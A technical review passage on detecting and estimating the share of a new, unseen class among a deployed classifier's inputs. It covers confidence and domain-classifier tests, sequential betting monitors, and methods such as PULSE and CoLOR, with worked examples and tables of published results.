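The last option is to train a domain classifier to tell the two batches apart, using half of each batch for training and the other half for testing. If its test accuracy is clearly above 50%, the batches differ. But if 5% of the deployment batch is a new class that the domain classifier recognises perfectly, and the remaining inputs are indistinguishable from the reference, its accuracy will be only 52.5%. The evidence is clear despite the low accuracy, because among 1,000 held-out inputs from each batch, the domain classifier confidently assigns 50 deployment inputs and no reference inputs to the deployment batch. The inputs it assigns there most confidently are also good ones to show a reviewer.

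### A confident cluster can raise average confidence

Many teams would naturally set an alarm for falling average confidence, or equivalently for rising uncertainty. Suppose known inputs have an average confidence of 0.90 and a new class, with an average of 0.97, makes up 5% of the batch. The average becomes

$$0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.97 = 0.9035$$

The classifier now mislabels at least one input in twenty, but its average confidence has risen, so the alarm will not go off.

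The predicted labels may still show the change. If the classifier has two equally common classes and gives the whole cluster the same label, that label's share rises from 50% to 52.5%. In a batch of 2,000 inputs, the share normally varies with a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points, so

$$z = \frac{0.525 - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 2000}} \approx 2.2$$

The p-value is about 0.025, assuming the usual share is exactly 50%. If engineers estimate that share from only 2,000 reference inputs, *z* drops to 1.6 and the difference is no longer significant. A large reference set is therefore worth having, and known-class inputs are usually easy to collect.

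Ordinary label shift could produce the same signal. If dogs rise from 50% to 52.5% of the animals, with no new class present, the share of "dog" labels rises by almost as much.

The choice of measurement affects the results in the plane example. The table gives the expected results for 2,000 animals, including 100 rabbits from one of the three clusters. The last column counts animals whose distance from the nearest known centre exceeds a threshold that accepts 99.9% of cats and dogs.

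| Batch | Average confidence | Labelled "dog" | Flagged by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs only | 0.977 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 5% from P | 0.978 | 1,050 | 72 |
| 5% from Q | 0.972 | 1,000 | 101 |
| 5% from R | 0.977 | 1,048 | 101 |

The average confidence varies by about 0.0016 from batch to batch, so only the drop in Q stands out. The label counts shift for P and R but not for Q, whose rabbits are split equally between the two labels. The rabbits in R get the same outputs as dogs, so the classifier's outputs for R have exactly the same distribution as for a batch with 52.5% dogs and no rabbits, and no test on the outputs could tell the two batches apart.

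The distance flags reveal all three clusters. Counting flags at a strict threshold works much better here than a KS test on the same scores because the threshold flags almost no known animals. But distance flags also have other causes. A worn lens that moved every animal up by three units would produce several hundred flags with no new class present.

Real classifiers can also stay confident while their accuracy falls. In *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments*, Jourdan, Sen and colleagues (2021) trained several kinds of classifier to recognise six gases, using the first ten months of a 36-month set of gas sensor recordings. Over the remaining 26 months, accuracy fell sharply for every classifier, but confidence fell for only some, most clearly for random forests, which average many decision trees. The study involved no new gases, so it shows only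 that steady confidence is weak evidence that a classifier still works.

### Detection rates in *Failing Loudly*

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many combinations of measurement and test on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They shifted the data by adding noise, by rotating, moving or enlarging images, by removing some or all examples of one class, and by making small changes designed to fool the classifier. They also combined some of these shifts, and varied their strength and the share of images affected. They ran each test at a 5% significance level.

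The table shows how often the tests detected a shift, averaged over all shifts, for different numbers of deployment images. The researchers did not run MMD on more than 1,000 images because the computation it needs grows quickly with batch size.

| What they compared | Test | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full softmax outputs | KS with Bonferroni | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
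| Predicted labels | Chi-squared | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Raw pixels | KS with Bonferroni | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Features from an untrained network | MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
| Domain classifier | Accuracy against 50% | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The softmax outputs did best overall, even for shifts that the guarantee of black-box shift detection does not cover. They did much better than predicted labels alone. The domain classifier needed more images than the other methods, partly because it uses half of them for training.

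None of the shifts introduced a new class, so these rates are only an indirect guide. The results for partly affected batches are the most relevant because a new class usually makes up a small part of the inputs. When a shift affected only 10% of the images, the test on softmax outputs detected it in 25% of cases with 100 images and 54% with 1,000. When it affected every image, the rates were 64% and 84%. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may work better when only 10% of the images are affected, which agrees with the flag counts in the plane. Removing examples of one digit or object class, a form of label shift, was also hard to detect, with a detection rate of 40% for 1,000 images.

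A statistically significant result may not matter in practice. The tests found a difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which researchers usually treat as random samples from the same source. Many of the images the domain classifier picked out were sixes, and on average the training sixes leaned slightly further to the right. The difference had little effect on the digit classifier's accuracy.

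To judge whether a shift is harmful, the researchers suggest labelling the images that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the deployment batch and checking how many the original classifier gets right. If those images belonged to a new class, the original classifier would get none of them right.

### When unknown images become more common

Some deployed classifiers always receive a few inputs from unknown classes, and their operators want to know when the share rises. Jafarzadeh, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) simulated this in *Automatic Open-World Reliability Assessment*, using a network trained on ImageNet's thousand classes and unknown images from 166 other classes in an earlier version of ImageNet. Each test had 4,000 images in batches of 100. Unknown images made up 1% of the first 2,000 images and a higher share of the rest. The researchers tried 24 higher shares, from 2%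 to 25%, and ran 10,000 tests for each.

They compared the average softmax confidence with methods that use more of the distribution. One method fits a bell-shaped curve to the confidences in each batch and measures how far it differs from a reference curve, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the batch has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the reference has mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the basic formula is

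$$\log\frac{s}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu-m)^2}{2s^2} - \frac12$$

Suppose the reference confidences have a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.10. If a new class produces both very confident and very uncertain predictions, the mean might stay at 0.90 while the standard deviation rises to 0.13. Comparing means would miss this change, but the divergence rises from 0 to 0.08. The researchers adjusted the curves because confidence cannot exceed 1.

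Another method counts only inputs that look very unfamiliar. It uses the extreme value machine, a classifier that estimates from distances in feature space how likely an input is to belong to each known class. Let *u* be one minus the highest of these probabilities, Δ a cut-off, ρ the usual share of unknown inputs, and *N* the size of the batch. The method raises an alarm when the following quantity is too large:

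$$\max\left(0,\; \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(0,\,u_i-\Delta)\;-\;\rho(1-\Delta)\right)$$

If ten images in a batch of 100 have *u* = 0.9 and no other image exceeds the cut-off, the result with Δ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.01 is 0.04 − 0.005 = 0.035.

Average softmax confidence had by far the lowest detection rate. The other methods performed about equally well with batches of 100, but with batches of 20 or 25, the methods based on the extreme value machine did better than the divergence of softmax confidences. When Jafarzadeh and colleagues set the thresholds to give no false alarms, even the best method missed the change in 5.68% of tests.

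The researchers chose their thresholds using examples of unknown images, which a team waiting for a new class may not have. They also kept the mix of known classes unchanged. In deployment, more inputs from known classes that are hard to classify could lower the network's confidence without any increase in unknown inputs.

### Training classifiers to disagree about a batch

Members of an ordinary ensemble often agree on inputs far from their training data, even though other classifiers that fit the same data would disagree. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, look for such classifiers deliberately. Their test, the Detectron, works as follows:

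1. Train a new version of the deployed classifier to keep the correct labels on the training data but to choose different labels from the deployed classifier on the new batch.
2. Remove the inputs on which the two classifiers disagree, and train another version to disagree on the rest. Repeat until there are up to five versions.
3. Record the share of the batch on which any version disagrees with the deployed classifier.
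4. Do the same for 100 random batches of known inputs of the same size, and raise an alarm if the new batch's share is higher than in 95% of them.

For an input that the deployed classifier labels *f*(*x*), the loss that encourages disagreement is

$$-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c \neq f(x)} \log p_c(x)$$

where *K* is the number of classes. It is lowest when the new version spreads all its probability equally over the other labels. In a batch of *m* inputs, each has a weight of 1/(*m* + 1), so disagreeing on the whole batch counts for less than getting one more training example right. The new versions should therefore disagree only where the training data allow it.

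The researchers also tested a variant that uses a KS test to compare the entropy of the versions' averaged predictions. The table gives the detection rates at a 5% false alarm rate for batches of 10 and 50 inputs. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer collection of photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes. The other data come from hospitals that did not contribute to the training set.

| Test | CIFAR-10.1 (10 / 50) | Tissue slides (10 / 50) | Heart disease records (10 / 50) |
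|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs | 7% / 12% | 16% / 87% | 13% / 46% |
| MMD with learned similarities | 24% / 5% | 42% / 69% | 9% / 27% |
| Domain classifier | 3% / 4% | 11% / 59% | 15% / 98% |
| Deep ensemble, entropy | 33% / 68% | 14% / 82% | 13% / 64% |
| Detectron, entropy | 35% / 92% | 97% / 100% | 45% / 100% |

These results are impressive for such small batches, but they concern covariate shift, where the known labels are still correct, and every input in a shifted batch came from the new source. If 5% of a batch of 50 came from a new class, the Detectron would have only two or three such inputs to disagree on, and Ginsberg and colleagues did not test whether that is enough.

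The result also depends on how flexible the classifiers are. In the plane, a classifier with a straight decision boundary cannot change its label for the centre of R without making more mistakes on cats and dogs. A classifier with the extra term −16 max(0, *x*₂ − 5) can do so with almost no extra mistakes. *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models* (Ginsberg, 2023) gives a similar example with linear, quadratic and more complex boundaries. But very flexible networks learn to disagree on nearly every input, known or not, if they are trained for too long, so training must stop early.

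The Detectron takes much more computation than a test on existing outputs. Engineers can do the 100 calibration runs in advance, but each new batch still requires more training. The method may therefore be better as a second check on a suspicious batch than for continuous monitoring.

### False alarms from repeated tests

A team that tests one batch a week at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes. In *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) points out that any test designed for one fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if someone keeps repeating it on a stable model.

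Ackerman and colleagues demonstrated the problem by drawing 100 numbers from an unchanging distribution and testing the average after the 20th number and each later one. At least one of these 81 tests gave a false alarm in 23% of simulations, far above the intended 5%. If each test had used a separate sample, the probability would have been 98.4%. The actual rate was lower because the tests shared most of their data.

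For their own experiments with a missing digit, they used change point models. After each new confidence value, the method uses a two-sample test to compare the values before and after every possible split point in the sequence. It raises an alarm if the largest difference exceeds a threshold, which rises over time to allow for the growing number of comparisons. The split point with the largest difference also serves as an estimate of when the new digit arrived.

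The researchers repeated the experiment 50 times for each of eight missing digits. A change point model that tested for any change in the distribution of confidence, using the Cramér-von Mises test, had a false alarm rate close to the intended 5%. A version that tested only for a change in the average had a rate of about 10%. Two simple methods that repeated an ordinary test without adjustment had far higher rates. The change point models missed few changes in most settings, but were worse at detecting a sudden rise in the new digit's share to 25% than a complete switch to the new digit.

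The classifier was sometimes more confident on the missing digit than on known digits, so the method for finding suspicious images looked for ranges of confidence, high or low, that had become more common. It showed the user up to ten images, and in many settings an average of 60% or more of them were the missing digit. A cluster making up only 5% of the inputs would be much harder to find. *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (2026), a study of changing streams of tabular data, describes new classes as a subtler change than other kinds of drift, particularly at shares that low.

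### Monitoring by betting

Statisticians have long studied tests that allow someone to look at the data after every observation. *WATCH* (2025), which presents one such method for deployed AI systems, traces this work back at least to Abraham Wald's sequential test of 1945. Several recent methods treat monitoring as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on the score of each new input before seeing it. The bets are fair, or slightly unfavourable, if nothing has changed:

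$$M_t = M_{t-1}\,b_t(X_t), \qquad \mathbb{E}\bigl[b_t(X_t)\mid \text{past}\bigr] \le 1 \ \text{ if nothing has changed}$$

Here $M_t$ is the wealth after input *t*, and $b_t(X_t)$ is the factor by which the bet multiplies it. Ville's inequality shows that the probability of such wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20. Engineers who raise an alarm at 20 therefore have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long they monitor.

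A common bet multiplies the wealth by $1 + \eta(p - \tfrac12)$, where *p* is the score's rank (the share of reference scores that are no higher) and η is the bet size, between −2 and 2. If nothing has changed, *p* averages about 0.5, so the bet is fair for any such η. With η = 1, a rank of 0.9 multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and a rank of 0.2 multiplies it by 0.7.

The kind of bet strongly affects how long detection takes. Suppose a new class makes up 5% of the inputs and all its scores are higher than any in the reference set. The average rank rises only from 0.5 to 0.525, so a bet on the average rank needs roughly 900 inputs for the wealth to reach 20, even with the best bet size of about 0.27. A gambler could instead bet that more than 1% of inputs will score above the reference set's 99th percentile. The best such bet multiplies the wealth by 5.95 for each input above that level and by 0.95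 for every other input. The wealth then reaches 20 after only about 50 inputs, including two or three from the new class. Strict flags have the same advantage over a KS test, and it disappears if the new class does not have extreme scores.

Some older betting methods add every new input to the reference set, so if a new class arrives, its inputs soon stop looking unusual. A fixed reference set avoids this problem, but if its scores happen to be slightly too low, ordinary inputs keep ranking too high, and a gambler could profit from that error even though the inputs have not changed.

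Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, use an earlier method that charges the gambler a tax to cover possible errors in the reference set. With 1,000 reference inputs and 95% confidence, the simplest version of the tax cancels any rise in the average rank of less than 0.043. A new class with a 5% share raises the average rank by at most 0.025, so this version would have little chance of detecting the class however long the test ran. Even with the full 0.025 rise, the gambler would need about 3,000 reference inputs to break even.

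The researchers wanted to detect late changes faster. A gambler who keeps betting while nothing changes gradually loses money to the tax and must win it back later. The researchers therefore divide the starting wealth among many gamblers who begin at different times and hold cash until then, so one of them starts betting soon after the change with its full share. When the change came after 4,000 to 8,000 unchanged inputs, this method detected it two to five times faster than earlier methods on artificial data and corrupted ImageNet photographs. The corrupted photographs are an example of covariate shift, so the result does not show how quickly the method would detect a new class.

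*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) avoids this penalty by computing the exact probability of each rank given the ranks seen so far. With a reference set of 99 inputs, a new input has 100 possible positions, each with probability 1/100. If the first new input scores above all 99 reference inputs, the probability that the next one will too rises to 2/101, because the reference set may contain too few high scores. The gambler then bets against these updated probabilities.

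They also show that a bet on the average rank can miss a symmetrical change. If half of a new class receives very high confidence and half very low, its average rank is still about 0.5. A second bet, based on how far each rank is from 0.5, detects this change. Engineers can divide the starting wealth equally between the two bets and keep the same limit on false alarms. In the worst case, one bet loses its whole share, and the other must multiply its share by 40 instead of 20 to trigger the alarm.

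Some betting methods have no proven limit on false alarms. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports false alarm rates of at most 1% for four classifiers on unchanged test data. The paper presents this as an experimental result because it does not prove that the bets remain fair when the method reuses one fixed reference set.

The proven limits assume that inputs are independent and that their distribution does not change. A wildlife camera may take twenty pictures of one fox, and its mix of species changes with the seasons, so alarms can be much more common in practice. Engineers can keep one picture from each visit and compare this July with last July instead of with January. The monitor may still raise an alarm if foxes have become more common since last July. Engineers then need to estimate the class proportions to find out whether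 label shift alone explains the alarm.

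## Estimating the share of the new class

Estimating the class proportions in a batch is harder when the batch may include a new class, because engineers have no labelled examples of that class.

The unlabelled target data help because they contain the new class. Most detection scores depend only on the training data, so they can miss a difference that sets the new class apart but doesn't help tell the known classes from each other. In the plane of cats and dogs, a classifier trained to tell source animals from target animals would learn that nearly all the animals around (2, 6) come from the target data. It would therefore use the second measurement, which the cat-and-dog classifier does not use.

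Under open-set label shift, where the known classes may change in frequency but not in appearance, the known part of the target mixture can be written out class by class:

$$p_t(x) = (1-\alpha)\underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \pi_j\, p_s(x\mid y=j)}_{p_{\text{known}}(x)} + \alpha\,p_{\text{new}}(x)$$

As before, α is the share of the new class, and $\pi_j$ is the share of class *j* among the known-class inputs in the target. Engineers can learn $p_s(x \mid y=j)$ from the labelled source data and $p_t(x)$ from the target data, but they have to work out α, the $\pi_j$ and $p_{\text{new}}$.

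### Why the data alone do not determine the share

Suppose a target batch contains 700 cats and dogs and 300 rabbits. Someone could claim that half of the 700 belong to the new class but look exactly like cats and dogs, which would make the new class 65% of the batch instead of 30%. No one could refute this claim using unlabelled data alone. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same argument to show that every share between the true one and 100% fits the data equally well.

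An estimate therefore needs an assumption about how the new class differs from the known ones. Garg and colleagues give three conditions, each about some set of inputs *A* and a matrix $M_A$. The matrix has a row for each input *x* in *A*, a column for each known class *j*, and entries $p_s(x \mid y=j)$.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Weak positivity | The new class never produces inputs in *A*, and the known classes differ enough there to work out their shares | $p_{\text{new}}(A)=0$; $M_A$ has full column rank |
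| Strong positivity | For each known class, *A* contains an input that no other class produces | $p_{\text{new}}(A)=0$; $M_A$ is diagonal with full rank |
| Separability | *A* contains all inputs from the known classes and none from the new class | $p_{\text{new}}(A)=0$; $p_s(A)=1$; $M_A$ has full column rank |

Full column rank means that no column is a weighted sum of the others. Weak positivity is necessary whenever every class has a share above zero, but not sufficient. Garg and colleagues show this with a numerical example, recast here as 1,000 target animals with five coat colours. The last two columns give the numbers of cats, dogs and new animals under two explanations.

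| Coat | Source cats | Source dogs | Target animals | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 40% | 56% | 356 | 120, 168, 68 | 76, 280, 0 |
| Brown | 30% | 30% | 207 | 90, 90, 27 | 57, 150, 0 |
| Grey | 20% | 10% | 90 | 60, 30, 0 | 38, 50, 2 |
| Ginger | 10% | 4% | 42 | 30, 12, 0 | 19, 20, 3 |
| White | 0% | 0% | 305 | 0, 0, 305 | 0, 0, 305 |
| Total | | | 1,000 | 300, 300, 400 | 190, 500, 310 |

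Both explanations match the target counts and the source percentages exactly. In the first, no new animal is grey or ginger, while in the second, none is black or brown. Each satisfies weak positivity with a different set *A*, and the data don't show which set is right. The new class's share could therefore be 40% or 31%.

Either strong positivity or separability is sufficient for estimating the new class's share. Under strong positivity, some coat colour would belong only to cats. If 10% of source cats and 3% of all target animals had that colour, cats would make up 30% of the target. Under separability, cats and dogs can share every colour, as long as the new class shares none with them.

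### A bound from one region

Suppose engineers have resampled the source data so that the known classes have the same proportions as in the target. A region of the input space holds 40% of this reweighted source data but only 30% of the target data. The known classes make up 1 − α of the target and put 40% of their inputs in the region, so

$$0.40\,(1-\alpha) \le 0.30$$

The known classes can therefore make up at most 75% of the target, and the new class makes up at least 25%.

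*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) gives a formula for the gap between this bound and the truth. In the notation used here, for a region *A*, it is

$$\frac{p_t(A)}{p_{\text{known}}(A)} = (1-\alpha) + \alpha\,\frac{p_{\text{new}}(A)}{p_{\text{known}}(A)}$$

The bound is exact when none of the new class's inputs fall in the region. If 10% of them fell there, the true share in the example would be one third, not a quarter.

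Suppose 30% of the target animals in the plane are rabbits from cluster R and the rest are cats and dogs in equal numbers. Half of all cats and dogs have a second measurement below zero, but almost no rabbits do. The region below zero therefore holds 50% of the source data and 35% of the target data. The ratio of target to source is 0.70, so the estimated share of the new class is 30%, which matches the true share.

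When the inputs are images, engineers can't search all possible regions. In an earlier paper, *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021), Garg, Wu and colleagues use a classifier to reduce the search to a single number. They worked on positive-unlabelled learning, in which the labelled examples all come from one class, the positives, and the unlabelled data mix that class with others. Ecologists face this problem when they have confirmed sightings of a species and a list of other sites where it might live. When looking for a new class, engineers can treat the reweighted source data as the positives and the target data as the unlabelled mixture.

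Their method, best bin estimation, trains a classifier to score how likely each input is to be positive, and considers only regions of the form "score at least *c*". Simply choosing the *c* with the lowest ratio would favour tiny regions that happen to contain few target inputs. The method therefore chooses the *c* that minimises the ratio plus a penalty:

$$\frac{\hat q_t(c) + (1+\gamma)\,\varepsilon}{\hat q_s(c)}, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\tfrac12 \log\tfrac{4}{\delta}}\;\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt m} + \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

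$\hat q_t(c)$ and $\hat q_s(c)$ are the shares of the *m* target inputs and the *n* source inputs that score at least *c*. Garg and colleagues set δ to 0.1 and γ to 0.01. The penalty is the term with ε, which is divided by $\hat q_s(c)$ and is therefore larger for regions that hold less of the source data. With 1,000 inputs of each kind, it is 0.22 for a region holding 40% of the source data and 1.74 for one holding 5%. After choosing *c*, the method drops the penalty and estimates the share of the positive class as $\hat q_t(c)/\hat q_s(c)$.

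The estimate is accurate if the highest-scoring inputs are almost all positive, a condition called a pure top bin. If some new-class inputs also get very high scores, the method overestimates the share of the known class and underestimates that of the new class.

### PULSE, step by step

With several known classes, engineers could estimate the new class's share by estimating each known class's share separately and subtracting the total from one. The result tends to be too low, because the separate estimates tend to be slightly too high and their errors add up. With 85 known classes, an average overestimate of 0.35 percentage points would make a new class that made up 30% of the target appear to have a share of almost zero.

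Garg and colleagues developed PULSE (positive and unlabelled learning post label shift estimation) to avoid this. It works as follows:

1. **Estimate the label shift among the known classes.** Train an ordinary classifier on part of the source data. For each known class, apply best bin estimation to the classifier's probability for that class, using held-out source and target data. Then rescale the estimates to add up to one. If they are 0.6 for dogs and 0.2 for cats, the known classes are 75% dogs and 25% cats.
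2. **Reweight the source.** Resample the source examples to match these proportions.
3. **Estimate the new share.** Train a second network, the separator, to tell the reweighted source from the target, and apply best bin estimation to its scores.
4. **Train the separator further on the likely new inputs.** Rank the target training inputs by the loss they would incur if labelled "new", and discard those with the highest loss. If the estimated new share is 25%, discard 750 of 1,000 inputs and train on the other 250 as examples of the new class. After each pass through the data, estimate the share and rank the inputs again.
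5. **Combine the two networks.** If the separator gives an input a probability *s*(*x*) of belonging to the known classes, the final probabilities are

$$p(\text{new}\mid x) = 1-s(x), \qquad p(j\mid x) = s(x)\,\frac{w_j\,p_j(x)}{\sum_i w_i\,p_i(x)}$$

Here $p_j(x)$ is the first classifier's softmax probability for class *j*, and $w_j$ is the estimated share of class *j* among known target inputs divided by its share in the source. If *s*(*x*) is 0.3 and the reweighted classifier gives "dog" 0.9 and "cat" 0.1, the final probabilities are 0.70 for "new", 0.27 for "dog" and 0.03 for "cat".

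Step 4 addresses a weakness of large networks, which can eventually memorise the target's many ordinary cats and dogs when trained to label everything in the target "new". Early in training, however, the network still gives most of these animals high scores for "known", because they look like source animals. Discarding these high-loss inputs at that stage means the network is no longer trained to label them "new". Garg and colleagues tested this on linear models with more weights than training examples (1,000 measurements per input and 250 examples of each kind). Models trained with older methods became less accurate as training went on, while those trained without the high-loss inputs stayed accurate.

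Step 1 can fail for the same reason that softmax confidence misses cluster R. Suppose again that the target is 35% cats, 35% dogs and 30% rabbits from R. The rabbits get the same probabilities as dogs, so even with unlimited data step 1 estimates 65% dogs and 35% cats, and the reweighted source contains too many dogs. In the region where dogs are most common and rabbits are absent, the ratio of target to source is 0.35 / 0.65 ≈ 0.54, so PULSE would estimate a new share of 46% instead of 30%, and could treat some of the cats as new. The separator can use the second measurement, but it can't correct the wrong class shares that step 1 gave the source data.

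Garg and colleagues prove that the estimated shares approach the true ones as the data grow, if the first classifier has a pure top bin for every known class. Their error bound grows with the number of known classes. If that number doubles, engineers would need roughly eight times as many source examples and four times as many target inputs to keep the bound about the same. The bound is a worst case, so real problems may need less data.

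### Results on seven data sets

Garg and colleagues tested PULSE on photographs, news articles, cell data, tumour slides and pictures of skin diseases. For each data set, they removed some classes from the source, kept them in the target as a single new class, and randomly changed the proportions of the known classes. The table compares PULSE with BODA, an older method that trains an extra "unknown" output on the target data, and with a plain domain classifier, which doesn't correct for label shift. The error is the absolute difference between the estimated and true shares of the new class.

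| Data set | True new share | New inputs found, PULSE | New inputs found, BODA | Share error, PULSE | Share error, BODA | Share error, domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.215 | 88.4% | 42.0% | 0.008 | 0.162 | 0.331 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.298 | 63.5% | 81.6% | 0.078 | 0.410 | 0.046 |
| Entity30 (photographs) | 0.394 | 72.2% | 67.2% | 0.054 | 0.189 | 0.135 |
| Newsgroups-20 (articles) | 0.373 | 83.6% | 34.1% | 0.061 | 0.167 | 0.176 |
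| Tabula Muris (mouse cells) | 0.637 | 88.8% | 87.0% | 0.058 | 0.079 | 0.071 |
| BreakHis (breast tumours) | 0.271 | 76.3% | 44.0% | 0.054 | 0.077 | 0.091 |
| DermNet (skin diseases) | 0.313 | 57.7% | 58.4% | 0.043 | 0.207 | 0.083 |

PULSE estimated the new class's share with the smallest error on six of the seven data sets. On CIFAR-100, BODA found more of the new inputs than PULSE did, but it labelled so many known inputs as new that its accuracy on the known classes was 17.7%, compared with 67.2% for PULSE.

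Methods that flag target inputs by comparing an uncertainty score with a fixed threshold did poorly on CIFAR-10. Three of them, DANCE, UAN and CMU, found 14.5%, 25.2% and 41.2% of the inputs from the new class. The choice of threshold was part of the problem, but even the best possible threshold only raised DANCE's overall accuracy from 70.4% to 75.6%, well below the 86.1% that PULSE reached without a threshold.

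PULSE did worse on CIFAR-100, where it had to estimate the proportions of 85 known classes. Its errors in those proportions added up to 0.365, four times the total on CIFAR-10. The plain domain classifier skips this step, which may explain why it estimated the new share better. However, the domain classifier found only 39.1% of the new inputs, and its advantage disappeared when the researchers moved more classes into the new group. At a true share of 0.57, its error was 0.187 and PULSE's was 0.088.

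These tests suit PULSE in two ways. The source and target images of each known class come from the same collection, so their appearance does not change. The new class is large in all seven tests, at 22% to 64% of the target. An error of 0.05 would be tolerable at those shares, but it would equal the entire share of a new class that made up 5% of the inputs. An additional test on photographs of faces had a smaller new class. Seven age groups were known, and people over 70, who made up about 11% of the target, were new. PULSE's error was 0.01, which is encouraging for a small class that resembles a known one, although this is only one data set.

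### Allowing the new class to overlap the known ones

Strong positivity and separability both require inputs that the new class never produces. Bell-shaped clouds, which extend without limit in every direction, do not strictly satisfy either condition. Liu, Liu and colleagues instead assume that the classes are related in a particular way. They take one known class as a baseline and assume that every other class *j*, including the new one, satisfies

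$$p(x\mid y=j) = p(x\mid y=1)\;e^{\,a_j + b_j^{\top}\phi(x)}$$

The researchers choose φ(*x*) in advance and estimate $a_j$ and $b_j$ from the data. The function φ(*x*) can be the measurements themselves, their squares, or the features of a pretrained network. The method is called semiparametric because it describes the ratios between classes with a few numbers but lets the baseline have any shape.

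With cats as the baseline in the plane, the exponent is 4*x*₁ for dogs and 4*x*₁ + 6*x*₂ − 18 for rabbits in R. The assumption therefore holds exactly with the two measurements as φ(*x*), even though the three clouds overlap. It also rules out the claim that the new class includes half of the cats and dogs, because such a class would need a sum of several exponentials, which no single exponential can match. If the rabbits formed a tighter cloud than the cats, φ(*x*) would also need the squares of the measurements.

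The method starts from a guess at the shares and the exponents and computes the probability that each target input belongs to each class. It then fits a logistic regression to the source and target data together, counting a target input that is 70% likely to be new as 0.7 of a new example. The average probability of "new" over the target becomes the next estimate of α. These steps repeat until the estimates settle. They may settle on a solution that isn't the best, so the researchers recommend trying several starting points.

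The method also gives confidence intervals, which PULSE does not. A 95% interval contains every share whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. Liu, Liu and colleagues tested the intervals on overlapping Gaussian classes, with 1,200 labelled and 1,200 unlabelled inputs and a true new-class share of 0.4. Over 1,000 repetitions, the intervals contained the true share 94% to 95% of the time. The root mean square error was 0.04, compared with 0.10 for PULSE. The simulated data satisfied the method's assumption exactly, so this is the most favourable case.

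They also used real data on 2,000 mobile phones in four price ranges, treating the most expensive range as the new class. The table shows the estimated shares in a target set of 1,250 phones.

| Price range | True share | Semiparametric estimate (95% interval) | PULSE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.2 | 0.207 (0.185–0.230) | 0.112 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.188 (0.166–0.210) | 0.133 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.191 (0.170–0.214) | 0.368 |
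| Highest (new) | 0.4 | 0.414 (0.387–0.442) | 0.388 |

PULSE estimated the new class's share slightly more accurately than the semiparametric method did, but its estimates for the known classes were far off. It classified 78.9% of phones correctly, compared with 94.5% for the semiparametric method. Either method would have worked equally well for a team that wanted only the size of the new class.

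The intervals allow for sampling error but not for a badly chosen φ(*x*), and engineers can't directly check the assumed form because the new class has no labels. The theory also assumes that the new class exists. If its share is zero, no data can determine its exponent and the usual interval is no longer valid, so engineers can't use the interval to decide whether there is a new class. The researchers leave data with very many features as an open problem, so the method is easier to recommend for a table of clinical measurements than for images.

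### When the known classes also change in appearance

All these estimates compare the target with source examples of the known classes, so they go wrong if those classes now look different. Suppose there are no rabbits, but a worn lens raises the second measurement of every cat and dog by one unit. That measurement is below zero for 50% of the source animals but only 16% of the target animals. The ratio is 0.32, so the calculation gives a new-class share of at least 68%.

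Chaudhari, Wald and Saria prove in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* that strong positivity is not enough once the known classes can change in appearance. No algorithm can then guarantee better results than chance, even if a perfect classifier exists. They instead assume that the new class doesn't overlap the known ones, and that every kind of known-class input in the target also occurs in the source. For example, foxes could appear at night more often than before in a reserve, as long as the source data include some foxes at night.

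The CoLOR method trains a network to flag at least a chosen share of the target as new while flagging as few source inputs as possible. A domain classifier is trained to separate the entire target from the source, so it also learns the differences between ordinary foxes in the two sets. Because the right share isn't known in advance, CoLOR tries several and keeps the version that flags the most target inputs while flagging less than 1% of held-out source inputs.

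The researchers tested the methods on photographs of places. The known classes were indoor scenes, and the new class was one kind of outdoor scene, which made up about 7% of the target on average. They changed the known classes by varying the mix of subtypes within each, such as different kinds of shop. The table includes the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is higher when a larger share of the flagged inputs are new.

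| Method | AUROC, known classes unchanged | AUROC, known classes changed | AUPRC, known classes unchanged | AUPRC, known classes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Domain classifier | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| CoLOR | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The domain classifier still had a high AUROC of 0.91 after the change in appearance, but its flags became much less reliable. PULSE did poorly even when the known classes stayed the same, so the change explains only part of its weakness here. The new class was much rarer than in the seven earlier tests, and Chaudhari and colleagues found that detection of a new class generally got worse as it became rarer.

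CoLOR's lead was smaller on other data. With networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, it had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.76 for ARPL, a method that doesn't use target data. CoLOR's assumptions exclude some common changes. If a camera deteriorates until its pictures of foxes are blurrier than any in the source data, CoLOR may flag those foxes as a new class.

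## Confirming the new class and responding to it

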